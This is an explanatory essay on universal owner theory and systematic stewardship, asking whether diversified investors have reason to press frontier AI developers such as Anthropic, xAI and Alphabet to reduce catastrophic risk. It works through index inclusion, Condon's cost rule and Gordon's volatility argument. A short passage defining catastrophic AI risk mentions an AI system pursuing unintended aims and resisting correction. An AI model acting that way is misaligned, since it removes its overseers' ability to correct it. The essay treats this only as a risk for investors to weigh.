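# Universal owner theory and investor stewardship against catastrophic AI risk

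## Diversified shareholders and the companies that build frontier AI

A universal owner is an investor so large and widely diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. The usual examples are big pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. According to universal owner theory, such an investor bears part of the harm each company in its portfolio does to the others, so it has a financial reason to press a company to stop harmful conduct even when stopping costs that company money. Advocates developed the theory mostly with pollution and climate change in mind, and some now apply it to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

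### Diversification and the risk it leaves

Diversifying means spreading money over many investments so that no single failure does much damage. If a saver puts $10,000 into one company and it goes bankrupt, she loses everything. If she had spread the money evenly over 100 companies, that bankruptcy would have cost her $100. But a recession that takes 20% off the value of every company costs her $2,000 whether she owns one company or a hundred.

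The bankruptcy is an example of company-specific risk, and the recession of systematic risk, which moves the whole market. A simple model shows how differently they behave. Give each company a yearly shock of its own, with standard deviation s, and add a shock that hits all companies alike, with standard deviation m. If the companies' own shocks are independent of one another, a portfolio split equally among n companies has a variance of

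m² + s²/n

Let s be 30% and m be 15%. The standard deviation of the saver's return is then about 33.5% with one company, 15.3% with a hundred and 15.0% with a thousand. Adding companies beyond the first hundred barely reduces the risk, and the 15% remains. Actual portfolios are more complicated, because shocks cluster by industry and recessions hit some companies harder than others, but they also carry some risk that diversification can't remove.

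(Systematic risk is easy to confuse with systemic risk, the risk that a system such as banking breaks down. A banking collapse would certainly move the whole market. So does a rise in interest rates, in which nothing breaks.)

The cheapest way to diversify is to buy an index fund. An index is a published list of companies with a weight for each, and an index fund holds shares in those companies in the same proportions. Many index funds are exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, whose units trade on a stock exchange like shares. At the end of April 2026, index funds that invest in US shares held about $14.4 trillion, compared with $8.2 trillion in funds whose managers pick stocks, according to industry figures in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Other Mega IPOs Denied Fast Index Entry*.

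### From the saver to the company

Most people with money in the stock market invest through an intermediary. A teacher, for example, pays into a pension fund, which is an asset owner, a body that invests for its own members or, in the case of a sovereign wealth fund, for a state. Some asset owners buy shares themselves, but many hire an asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock or Vanguard that invests other people's money for a fee. The manager then usually casts the votes that come with the shares, so the teacher whose retirement is at stake is two contracts away from the person who votes.

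Stewardship means using a shareholder's position to influence the company. Shareholders elect the board and, in many countries, vote on executive pay. They can also file proposals for other shareholders to vote on, for example that the company publish a report on some risk. Large holders get private meetings with directors and executives, and they can write open letters or announce in advance how they will vote. An investor who picks stocks can also sell, or threaten to. An index fund has to hold what is in the index, so an asset owner that dislikes a company's conduct can either try to change that conduct or move its money to a different index.

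### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a national economy or worse. Somebody could misuse a capable model to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. A system that thousands of firms depend on could fail by accident, and the failure could spread. People might also lose control of an AI system that pursues aims its developers never intended and resists correction. In the most extreme case, loss of control ends in human extinction. Specialists disagree widely about how likely these harms are, and they disagree most about loss of control.

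### Who owns the developers

Anybody with a broad index fund has owned shares in some AI developers for years. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft all went public long before the current models existed. In early December 2026, Alphabet made up 9.19%, Microsoft 8.95% and Meta 4.14% of the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026).

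xAI, which makes the Grok models, reached the stock market inside SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX made its debut on 12 June 2026, as Reuters' *SpaceX set to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) records. It sold $75 billion of shares at $135 each, which valued the company at nearly $1.75 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026). An investor who searches a portfolio for AI by industry label will miss it. The index provider MSCI files SpaceX under "alternative carriers", a telecommunications category, because satellite internet brings in most of its revenue, as MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) explains.

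Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026, despite letters asking it to delay. NDTV Profit (2026) gives the terms. The company sold 980 million Class A shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it first marketed, and raised about $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The underwriting banks' option to take more shares lifted the total to $93.5 billion. The price valued the whole company at around $1.5 trillion. Technology and chip companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, so an index investor also owns a little of Anthropic through them. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to Asianet Newsable. They later fell below $83, then climbed back above the opening price.

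OpenAI is still private. In June it was planning an IPO as soon as the autumn, according to the Associated Press' *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs* (2026), but it had not held one by December. Most pension savers hold OpenAI only indirectly, mainly through Microsoft, a long-standing investor.

Investors have less power over these companies than they might expect from the price of their shares, because founders dominate shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and a trust has special powers over Anthropic's board.

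### How a new listing gets into index funds

New companies used to wait weeks or months before the main indices took them in. Several index providers now have "fast entry" rules for very large listings, and these rules put SpaceX and Anthropic into ordinary savings products within weeks. The process runs like this:

1. The company lists, and the index provider uses an early closing price to test its size. MSCI, which provides the MSCI World index of companies in developed countries, required a total value of about $26 billion for a US company in May 2026, and about $13 billion in free float, the shares that outsiders can actually trade. FTSE Russell compares the value of the shares on offer with the total value of the 500th-largest US company, which was $17.5 billion in June according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). Nasdaq requires a place among the 40 largest companies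 in the Nasdaq-100.
2. The provider announces the addition and lets a set number of trading days pass: five at FTSE Russell, ten at MSCI, fifteen at Nasdaq.
3. The provider gives the company a weight. Most weight by free float and ignore the shares that founders, employees and early backers cannot yet sell.
4. Funds that track the index buy, typically at the closing price just before the change takes effect. A $100 billion fund buys $120 million of a company with a weight of 0.12%, whatever the price that day and whatever the fund's managers think of the company.

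Only some of these rules are new. MSCI dates its rule to 2007 and denies changing it for anyone, although Reuters counted it among the providers that relaxed their requirements to attract big listings. Nasdaq did shorten its wait, which had been at least three months. FTSE Russell adopted fast entry for its US indices only on 26 May 2026, and no IPO of the previous five years would have been large enough to qualify. FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026) shows that it also considered relaxing, for the biggest companies, its older requirements that at least 5% of the shares trade freely and that the public hold at least 5% of the votes. Clients were divided. FTSE Russell kept both minimums but gave companies 12 months to meet them if the shortfall comes from lock-ups, the agreements that stop insiders selling straight after an IPO. Public shareholders who hold only 5% of the votes have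 little power to influence a company by voting.

Press reports gave at least three different dates for Anthropic's entry into FTSE Russell's indices. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, had 11 December, Mint had 14 December and Asianet Newsable had 21 December. All three are right. FTSE Russell runs two families of indices. The Russell US family, which includes the Russell 1000, changes after the close of trading on Friday 11 December, and the new list applies from Monday the 14th, as the schedule from FTSE Russell (2026) sets out. The date of 21 December belongs to the FTSE Global Equity Index Series, which includes the FTSE All-World. Under the bare five-day rule Anthropic would have entered both in late November. The research firm Morningstar, in a note covered by Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock's $1.5T Debut Won't Immediately Move The Needle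 For Nasdaq*, expected FTSE Russell to wait for its December changes because trading is thin around Thanksgiving. (The reports of SpaceX's entry into the Russell 1000 are harder to square. Wang puts it roughly a week after the June debut, and Dow Jones Newswires' *INDEXÄNDERUNG/SpaceX steigen in den Nasdaq-100 auf* (2026) puts it on 6 July.)

The S&P 500, which more money tracks than any other share index, is the big exception. Its operator, S&P Dow Jones Indices, considered cutting its 12-month waiting period to six months and exempting giant companies from its profit test. It rejected both changes in June because it held that size alone should not earn a company an exception, according to Bary's *SpaceX must wait a year to be part of S&P 500*. A candidate must have made a profit under US accounting rules in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. Anthropic lost $104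 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though mostly through changes in the value of items on its books, according to extraETF's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026), a German guide for fund investors. The guide puts the company's earliest possible entry at the end of 2027. S&P's broader indices, such as its Total Market Index, have looser rules, and Morningstar thought Anthropic would probably qualify for them.

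| Index | Anthropic's entry | Estimated weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI World | Close of 30 November 2026 | 0.09% at $83 a share, 0.12% at $111.50 | Asianet Newsable; extraETF |
| Russell 1000 | In force from 14 December 2026 | SpaceX, before its listing: 0.11% | FTSE Russell; FTSE Russell |
| FTSE All-World | 21 December 2026 | SpaceX, before its listing: 0.08% of the developed-country part | Asianet Newsable; FTSE Russell |
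| Nasdaq-100 | 21 December 2026 | Up to about 1% | NDTV Profit; extraETF |
| S&P 500 | End of 2027 at the earliest | None yet | extraETF |

The SpaceX figures are a fair guide to Anthropic's weight in the FTSE Russell indices, because FTSE Russell assumed a company worth $1.5 trillion with $70 billion of shares on the market, and Anthropic sold slightly more than $70 billion. The Nasdaq-100 figure is higher because Nasdaq counts three times a newcomer's free float, and it may still be too low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expected Nasdaq-100 entry to bring more than $12 billion of buying. The products that track the index hold a little over $800 billion, so JPMorgan's estimate would imply a weight nearer 1.5%.

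These weights are tiny for a company worth $1.5 trillion because the free float is only about 6% of the shares. Index funds' purchases are large relative to that float. Before the listing, the analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds would end up buying 28% or 29% of the shares on offer. More shares will count toward the weights as lock-ups expire. By extraETF's estimate, Anthropic's weight in MSCI World at the offer price would be around 1.5% if all its shares traded freely.

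Asset owners still have some choice over which AI companies they hold. MSCI and FTSE Russell both say that their sustainability indices may leave out a newly listed company until there is enough data on it, so a pension fund that tracks one of these indices can hold the rest of the market for a while without holding Anthropic.

### How much of the market is AI

For now the older companies matter far more to a diversified investor than Anthropic does. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Ben Caldecott (2026), who works on an investor framework called Silicon Boundaries, counted seven AI-related giants: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. Together they made up about a fifth of MSCI World in late October 2026. Broadcom and Nvidia are on the list as chip suppliers, so the share in companies that train frontier models is smaller. The "Magnificent Seven" technology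 companies were worth $22.4 trillion in the spring, or about 30% of the $75.6 trillion Russell 3000 index (FTSE Russell, 2026), but that index covers only US shares and the seven include Apple and Tesla.

By Caldecott's count, a saver with $10,000 in an MSCI World fund has about $2,000 in the seven giants. By extraETF's estimate, she has about $12 in Anthropic. Nearly all the rest is in companies that do not build frontier AI and that an AI catastrophe could badly damage, such as banks, insurers, drug makers, retailers and utilities. Does owning all these companies give her pension fund a reason to make AI developers safer, and the means to do it?

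## How a harm to other companies becomes a cost to the shareholder

The argument that broad ownership gives a fund such a reason is about thirty years old. Most accounts credit the term "universal owner" to the American shareholder activists Robert Monks and Nell Minow, whose *Watching the Watchers* (1996) was a revision of their *Corporate Governance* (1995). James Hawley and Andrew Williams then built the theory. In 2011, two UN-backed bodies, the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) and the UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), published *Universal Ownership*, which added numbers.

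### The argument, premise by premise

1. Institutions own most of the stock market. Hawley and Williams (1997), in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*, put the holdings of pension funds, mutual funds and similar bodies at over half of the shares in the 1,000 largest American companies. By the end of 2009 institutions held 73%, according to a figure that PRI and UNEP FI cite.
2. A large institution owns a little of nearly everything and can't easily get out. Selling big stakes pushes the price down, and an index fund has to hold the index. Its returns therefore follow the market as a whole.
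3. Companies impose costs on others without paying for them, and some of the victims are companies in the same portfolio. PRI and UNEP FI give the example of ground-level ozone, which forms from the emissions of power stations, waste sites and traffic. In 2000 it destroyed crops worth $14 billion to $26 billion. Smaller harvests raise prices for food companies, so an investor who owns both the power company and the food company loses at the second some of what she earns at the first.
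4. A company can therefore raise its own profit and lower the value of the portfolio.
5. Shareholders elect boards and vote on proposals, so the institution can do something about it.

It follows that the institution should press a company to stop whenever stopping saves the rest of the portfolio more than it costs that company. Hawley and Williams went further in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), arguing that diversification gave institutions a "quasi-public" interest in the health of the whole society. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, likewise held that universal owners' long-term interests "to a large degree coincide" with those of the whole economy. Hawley's claim is much stronger than the conclusion of the five steps because it requires most of the harm to come back to the portfolio, rather than only some of it.

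Writers also disagree about who counts as a universal owner. PRI and UNEP FI include any large, well-diversified institution. Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, reserves the term for asset owners such as pension funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds. She calls the big index fund firms "universal managers" and argues that their incentives conflict with their clients' interest in preventing catastrophes.

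*Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism*, a law article, distinguishes the theory from the more familiar advice to avoid companies that might get into trouble. An investor who follows that advice treats pollution as a risk that the polluter will one day have to pay for, through regulation or a damaged reputation. For a universal owner, the pollution already imposes costs on the other companies she owns. The BP oil spill of 2010, one of PRI and UNEP FI's examples, is therefore a poor illustration of the theory. Pension funds did lose money on the spill, since BP shares made up about 8% of their UK shareholdings. But they lost it mainly because BP itself faced $39.9 billion in liabilities, so even a shareholder who owned only BP had a strong reason to want the well made safe.

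### When the owner gains

The law professor Madison Condon gives the decision rule in words. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, a shortened version of her 2020 article, argues that a diversified owner should want to curb a harm if its share of the cost is lower than its share of the benefit to the whole portfolio. In symbols, let s be the fraction of company A that the owner holds, and let c be the amount a safety measure takes off A's value. Let sⱼ be the fraction it holds of each other company j, and hⱼ the expected harm that company j avoids. The owner gains if

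Σ sⱼhⱼ > s × c

Both sides are net figures. If the measure also protects A from an accident of its own, c is smaller. If company j loses something because useful AI arrives later, or if a rival continues the dangerous work, hⱼ is smaller. The rule uses only average losses, whereas the law professor Jeffrey Gordon has a version based on how much returns vary.

In a hypothetical example, an owner holds 1% of every listed company. A safety measure would cost an AI developer $20 billion and cut by 0.5 percentage points the chance of an incident that would cost other listed companies $6 trillion. The expected harm avoided is 0.5% of $6 trillion, or $30 billion. The owner would lose $0.2 billion on its stake in the developer and gain an expected $0.3 billion on its other holdings, for a net expected gain of $0.1 billion. A shareholder who owns only the developer would lose money because it has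 no other holdings to benefit.

The 1% applies to both the cost and the benefit, so it cancels. Somebody who owns a hundred-thousandth of every company also gains from the measure, but only $100,000, which would hardly pay for a campaign. The size of a diversified owner's stake therefore determines only whether the benefit is worth pursuing.

The rule also doesn't give the owner a reason to oppose every external cost. If a company gains $20 billion by doing $15 billion of damage to the others, an investor who owns the same percentage of each company is better off letting it continue.

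### What the 2011 study measured

PRI and UNEP FI hired the research firm Trucost to estimate the external costs of environmental damage. Trucost reviewed more than 1,000 studies to find a price for each kind of damage, then multiplied the prices by the quantities of pollution and resources in 2008. For greenhouse gases it used $85 a tonne, from the British government's Stern Review of climate economics. Where companies published too little data, Trucost used an input-output model, which estimates the pollution of a company and its suppliers from data on trade between 464 industries.

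| Trucost's estimate for 2008 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All human activity | $6.6 trillion, or 11% of world GDP |
| Greenhouse gases alone | $4.5 trillion |
| The 3,000 largest listed companies | $2.15 trillion |
| Companies in a $10 billion world index portfolio, in proportion to the shares held | $560 million |

The last figure came to more than half of the companies' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Trucost counted the costs that listed companies cause, but the owner's decision depends on the costs that listed companies bear, so the figure does not forecast investors' losses. For example, the $560 million includes the full cost of a child's asthma, even though shareholders may never bear any of it.

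PRI and UNEP FI admit a "lack of empirical data" on the link between universal owners' portfolios and the wider economy, so they derive it with algebra. The value of a universal owner's portfolio is its share of all companies' future cash flows, discounted to the present. They assume that those cash flows are a stable proportion of GDP, so a loss of 11% of GDP would reduce the portfolio's cash flows by about 11%.

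The algebra is correct, but 11% is the wrong figure to use in it. The $4.5 trillion for greenhouse gases is the present value of damage spread over up to 200 years, and it includes harm to health and nature that has no market price. PRI and UNEP FI accept that GDP statistics would miss some of these costs. The study is good evidence that companies do a great deal of uncompensated damage, but it tells us little about how much of that damage shareholders end up bearing.

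### Condon's oil-company calculation

Condon supposes that BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and that each share price falls by 20%. BlackRock's stakes would lose $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, she ran DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, once as normal and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed each year until 2100. She added up the difference in damage over 100 years, discounted it at 7% a year, and found that BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of damage. The benefit exceeds the loss, so on these figures BlackRock should intervene.

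The margin is not large, because a fall of about 31% instead of 20% would wipe out the gain. (A 20% fall that costs $6.3 billion implies stakes worth $31.5 billion.) Condon calls the exercise an oversimplification and leaves out how supply and demand would respond. If other producers pumped the oil that Exxon and Chevron gave up, the benefit would shrink while the loss stayed the same. She also assumes, citing the 2011 study, that climate damage reduces the portfolio's cash flows in proportion. The $3.4 billion net gain would go to BlackRock's clients, who own the money it invests.

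There is also an error in the other direction. In a March 2025 lecture, written up by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI, 2025), Condon criticised DICE for badly underestimating catastrophes. It ignores tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets. A better model might give a much larger benefit, but we can't tell how much larger from this calculation.

Condon thinks investors' climate campaigns are evidence that they act to protect their whole portfolios. In 2017 shareholders filed 18 proposals asking fossil fuel and utility companies to analyse how they would fare if the world limited warming to two degrees, and the proposals won 41% support on average. Index funds were among the most vocal in demanding this disclosure, even though they can't sell the shares in response to it. Shareholders with concentrated holdings seemed less keen. This fits her theory, but the investors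 mostly told the companies that they were unprepared for regulation and cheaper renewables, and that may have been their real concern.

### Harm that never reaches the portfolio

In a second version of the invented example, the incident does $12 trillion of harm in total, but listed companies bear only $3 trillion of it. The measure still costs the developer $20 billion and cuts the chance of the incident by 0.5 percentage points. Society avoids an expected $60 billion of harm, three times the cost. The owner of 1% of every company gains an expected $0.15 billion but loses $0.2 billion, so it should oppose the measure. With these numbers, the owner gains on net only if listed companies bear more than a third of the total harm.

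In economics, an owner internalises a cost when it bears the cost itself and so has a reason to reduce it. A universal owner internalises harm to other people only where that harm lowers the profits of companies it owns. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a power grid for a month, a listed utility would pay for repairs and listed insurers would pay claims, and both losses would reach the portfolio. If an uninsured family restaurant closed, the family would bear that loss. Its waiters' lost wages would affect the portfolio only because the waiters would buy less. If the government borrowed to help them and later raised company taxes, the portfolio would bear a little more of the harm.

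Share ownership is too concentrated to close this gap. CFA Institute's *like capitalism but worse* (2020), a review of work by political economist Benjamin Braun, cites his figures that the richest 10% own 86% of corporate equity, directly or through funds, and the bottom half own none. Even a teacher with a pension is only partly covered, because her fund's returns don't include harm to her job or health.

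The fraction of the harm that returns to the owner could be very small. In the same lecture, according to ECGI, Condon compared BlackRock's estimated exposure to climate losses, about $8.2 billion, with the more than $900 billion of damage from its investments, valued at the social cost of carbon. That is less than one cent on the dollar, though the ratio is rough because the two figures come from different methods, and an AI incident might hit companies much harder than climate change does. If the same ratio applied to the example, the owner would support the measure only up to a cost of about $550 million, even though society would gain from it at any cost below $60 billion.

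A shareholder's calculation gives the least weight to people not yet born, because discounting shrinks harm in the far future. At Condon's 7% discount rate, a dollar of damage in 50 years counts for about 3 cents today. At 1.4%, the rate implicit in the Stern Review's carbon price, it counts for 50 cents. A universal owner also can't lose more than the value of its portfolio, so human extinction would cost it the same amount as a permanent collapse of the stock market.

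### Unequal holdings

The example so far assumes that the owner holds the same fraction of every company. Few investors do, and when the fractions differ, they no longer cancel. In the first version of the example, where other listed companies bear $6 trillion, the owner gains only if its fraction of the developer is less than 1.5 times its fraction of the other companies.

| Investor | Fraction of the developer | Fraction of the others | Loss | Gain |
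|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal owner | 1% | 1% | $200 million | $300 million |
| Fund tilted toward AI | 2% | 1% | $400 million | $300 million |
| Index fund just after a listing | 0.06% | 1% | $12 million | $300 million |
| Founder | 10% | 0.025% | $2 billion | $7.5 million |

The index fund owns 1% of each company's freely traded shares. If only about 6% of the developer's shares trade freely, as at Anthropic after its listing in November 2026, the fund owns 0.06% of the developer. It then has very little to lose from the measure and would gain from it even if other listed companies bore only $3 trillion in losses. With losses of that size, the fund would no longer have a reason to support the measure once about three quarters of the developer's shares traded freely and it had bought 1% of them.

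One asset manager may run all three kinds of fund in the table. Condon points out that managers usually vote all their funds' shares the same way, so a vote that helps savers in the broad fund can hurt savers in the technology fund. A pension fund that pays all its members from one pool avoids this problem.

The founder in the table has $100 billion in the developer, which is worth $1 trillion, and another $25 billion spread over other companies that are together worth $100 trillion. That puts 80% of the founder's wealth in one company. Dharmapala and Khanna, in *Controlling Externalities*, found that the controlling shareholders of large technology companies around the world typically have between about 50% and nearly 100% of their wealth in one company. Many of these founders hold special shares that would let them sell most of their stake and keep control, but they generally don't diversify.

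Moderate diversification would do little to make the measure worthwhile for the founder. If the founder held as much in other companies as in the developer, the gain from the measure would rise to $30 million, but the loss would still be $2 billion. To break even while keeping 10% of the developer, the founder would need nearly $7 trillion of shares in other companies.

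## Systematic stewardship: lowering risks that diversification cannot remove

Condon's rule compares the average cost of a safety measure with the average harm it prevents. But a diversified shareholder can also gain from a measure that makes her returns less uncertain without changing their average. In *Systematic Stewardship*, Jeffrey Gordon (2022) uses this gain to work out how index funds should vote.

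### From portfolio theory to voting

Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, starts from modern portfolio theory, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. In this theory, investors like high returns and dislike risk, so they judge a portfolio by its return relative to its risk. Since anybody can diversify almost for free, the market pays investors only for bearing systematic risk, which remains after diversification.

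An index fund already diversifies as widely as it can and charges very little, so one of the few other ways its managers could try to help their clients is by lowering systematic risk. Finance scholars usually take this risk as given, but Gordon thinks that part of it depends on what companies and governments do. His main evidence is the financial crisis of 2007–2009, in which banks took excessive risks, the whole market crashed, and governments then passed reforms to make another crash less likely. If systematic risk can be lowered in this way, a fund serves its clients by voting for measures that lower it.

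Systematic stewardship can mean accepting lower profits at some companies. Suppose a hedge fund wants a large bank to take bigger risks and the bank's management refuses. An investor who holds shares only in the bank might side with the hedge fund. Gordon thinks an index fund should consider siding with management, because the bank's failure could damage the fund's other holdings.

In "Systematic Stewardship", Jeffrey Gordon is wary of grander claims about what universal owners can do, because much of the economy is privately held and never enters their portfolios, and governments won't hand their powers to fund managers. His own argument depends on how a fund invests rather than on the size of its manager.

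### What lower volatility is worth

The usual measure of return relative to risk is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − safe return) / standard deviation

Suppose shares return 8% a year on average, government bills return a safe 3%, and the standard deviation of the share market is 15%, as in the earlier example. The Sharpe ratio is 5/15, or 0.33. If safer banks reduce the standard deviation to 12% and the average return stays at 8%, the ratio rises to 5/12, or 0.42.

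A saver can use the higher ratio to earn more at the same risk. Suppose she can tolerate a standard deviation of 12%. Before the change, she had to keep 20% of her savings in bills and earned 7% on average. Afterwards, she can put everything into shares and earn 8%. Over 30 years, $10,000 would grow to about $101,000 on average instead of $76,000.

### If investors already get paid for risk

The calculation assumes that the average return stays at 8%. The law professor Jill Fisch questioned this assumption in her 2020 comments on an earlier version of Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship*, asking whether investors are already compensated for bearing risk and whether market returns would fall if stewardship reduced it. Standard finance theory suggests that returns would fall. Shares return more than government bills because they are riskier, so if they become safer, investors will accept lower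 returns.

The best reply is that lower risk first raises prices. Suppose a share in the whole market pays $8 a year on average, forever. If investors require an 8% return, 5 percentage points above the safe rate, the share costs $100. In the simplest textbook model, that extra return is proportional to the variance of the market's returns. When their standard deviation falls from 15% to 12%, the extra return falls to 3.2 points, so investors require only 6.2% and the price rises to about $129. Anybody who already owned the share has gained about $29. If she keeps it, she still receives $8 a year on average, with less uncertainty, and her return is lower only as a percentage of the new price.

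Gordon doesn't do this calculation, but he writes that a risk the market has priced "is a drag on the stock price", which implies that the price should rise when the risk falls.

The reply works only for people who already own shares. Somebody who starts saving after the rise pays $129 for the same $8 a year. Her Sharpe ratio is 3.2/12, or 0.27, compared with 0.33 for savers before the risk fell, so Fisch's worry is justified for new buyers. A pension fund with large existing holdings and few new contributions would gain a lot. A young fund that will buy most of its shares later could lose as an investor, although its members would live in a safer economy. The price would also rise less if the safe interest rate went up, which might happen if people became less afraid of a crash and bought fewer government bonds.

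Fisch's objection is weaker when the risk is a disaster. She also asked whether systematic stewardship raises returns or reduces risk, and preventing a disaster does both. A 0.5% chance each year of losing 60% of the market's value lowers the average annual return by about 0.3 percentage points, so removing that chance would benefit current shareholders even if they didn't mind risk. Gordon adds that high systematic risk can push companies into costly financing and operating decisions, which would reduce profits even in years without a disaster.

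### Choosing a risk to target

Gordon never lists his tests for a suitable target, but his discussion contains five:

1. The risk has to affect the whole economy. Statisticians have found many factors that make groups of shares move together, such as company size, and most of them would be useless as targets.
2. Ideally it is a risk that could materialise suddenly and do great damage. Gordon cites research on "rare disasters", according to which the possibility of a crash affects share prices even in calm years.
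3. It has to come from the conduct of companies in the portfolio. Better schools would probably raise returns, but governments decide how to run schools.
4. Fund managers have to be able to judge it, including how much return is worth giving up to reduce it.
5. Pressure from shareholders, or regulation that they support, has to be able to reduce it.

Financial stability fits these tests best. The S&P 500 fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, and American shareholders lost nearly $8 trillion. Banks in the portfolio caused much of the damage, partly because their executive pay rewarded risk-taking.

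Of the candidates, Gordon discusses climate change most. He cites an estimate by Solomon Hsiang and colleagues (2017) that the American economy loses 1.2% of GDP for each degree of warming. He worries more about abrupt changes, for example in ocean currents or the Antarctic ice shelf, which would be irreversible and hard to predict.

His third candidate, social stability, is more tentative. Diversified shareholders lose little when any one company fails, so they favour companies that concentrate on one business and take risks. An employee can't spread her career over many companies, so she bears much of the loss when one of these risks goes wrong. If enough people resent this, they may vote for policies that hurt the whole market. An index fund might therefore support managers who resist layoffs. The argument is interesting partly because it makes diversification itself a source of systematic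 risk. But Gordon doesn't estimate how large the backlash would be or how much avoiding a few layoffs would reduce it.

### Why index funds should leave performance to others

Gordon thinks an index fund generally wastes its clients' money when it pushes individual companies to perform better, because most of one company's gain comes from its rivals. If Burger King improves its restaurants, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and the fund owns both.

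Gordon considers a fund manager with 5% of Apple, which was then worth nearly $3 trillion. If the manager could raise Apple's value by 5%, its funds would gain $7.5 billion on their Apple shares, and at a fee of 0.1% the manager would earn another $7.5 million a year. But he expects most of the gain to come at the expense of other large companies in the same funds, such as Google and Microsoft.

Index funds are also badly placed to run such campaigns. They don't research individual companies before buying them, whereas activist hedge funds specialise in finding badly run companies and buy concentrated stakes to profit from fixing them. An index fund that paid for a campaign would share any benefit with every rival fund tracking the same index. And if it got involved in the business decisions of competing companies, it would weaken its best defence against an antitrust claim, which is that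 it has no way to influence those decisions.

Competing funds would get a free benefit from lower systematic risk too. Gordon replies that managers charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so a crash reduces their own income, but he accepts that this may not be enough to make them act. (He also argues that ordinary shareholders may vote for the good of their whole portfolio, and that competition law shouldn't object to reducing a risk that threatens consumers too.)

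Disclosure is the least demanding tool. If companies had to publish how much they contribute to a systematic risk and how exposed they are to it, traders could price the risk, and a low share price would put pressure on the worst companies. Fisch doubts that investors should seek disclosure one company at a time. She and Cynthia Williams had already petitioned the American securities regulator for a general rule on environmental, social and governance disclosure.

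To decide whether an index fund should act at a particular company, Gordon asks whether somebody else will bring proposals and whether that company's conduct matters on its own. On climate, campaign groups and specialised funds already file proposals, and no single company can change the climate much, so an index fund can wait and vote on those proposals. Banks need more direct attention because one failure can spread through the economy, and the hedge funds that usually bring proposals tend to want more risk.

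### Raising the market's return

Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley want investors to improve the return of the market as a whole, as well as reduce its risk. In *Moving Beyond Modern Portfolio Theory* (2021), they criticise finance scholars for treating systematic risk as something investors can only accept. Fisch's objection applies less to their version of systematic stewardship than to Gordon's, because higher profits benefit shareholders whether or not investors demand a smaller reward for bearing risk.

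*C2ES's Approach to Investor Stewardship*, a climate primer (Karamally 2026), cites their book for the claim that systematic risk accounts for three-quarters or more of the variation in long-term returns. In the simple model from earlier, the market-wide shock accounts for even more, 96% of the variance of a portfolio of 100 companies. But these percentages don't measure how much of the risk shareholders can influence. Much of it comes from recessions and changes in interest rates, which a shareholder vote won't prevent.

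### Catastrophes that past returns don't show

Quigley's version focuses on risks with fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If share returns follow a bell curve with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, a 60% loss in one year should happen less than once in 300,000 years. Adding a separate 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that causes such a loss raises the standard deviation only to about 15.7%, but it gives a saver a 14% chance of living through at least one catastrophe in 30 years.

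An investor who studies past returns could easily miss this. If a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, there is a 78% chance that 50 years of data contain none. The Sharpe ratio would also understate the danger to somebody about to retire, because in that ratio the catastrophe is only a small addition to ordinary volatility.

Quigley therefore wants universal owners to protect the stable society and environment on which the economy depends, not just to smooth returns. Her version suits AI catastrophe better than Gordon's because the main concern is a large and possibly permanent loss. It also requires a fund to act on a probability it can't estimate from market data.

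### Limits for every company

The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit, is concerned that a company that behaves well may lose business to one that doesn't. It wants diversified investors to set limits on harmful conduct that all companies must follow, even those that lose money by doing so. According to Gordon, its founder, Frederick Alexander, wrote in 2020 that "the global investor community" is the right place to make the collective decisions that a sustainable economy needs.

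An article in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* makes the financial case for putting the whole market ahead of individual companies. It estimates that a typical 32-year-old worker will have 7% to 14% less in retirement if the world economy misses the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The extra profit that some companies make by ignoring climate change can't make up for that loss.

In *Systematic Stewardship on the Waterbed*, Tröger (2026) accepts the logic of systematic stewardship but argues that pressure on a few companies can move the harm elsewhere, much as pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. If activists make some builders use less cement, for example, the price of cement falls and other builders buy more. It therefore matters whether the limits cover everyone. His model doesn't determine how much of the harm moves, because that depends on demand and on how easily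 the other companies can expand.

The same could happen in AI. Suppose a developer delays a model for safety tests and loses $30 billion of business to a rival. An index fund that owns the same fraction of both companies loses nothing when that business moves. But if the rival skips the tests, the fund may get no safety benefit either. A limit that both developers respect would solve this problem, provided that no third developer ignores it.

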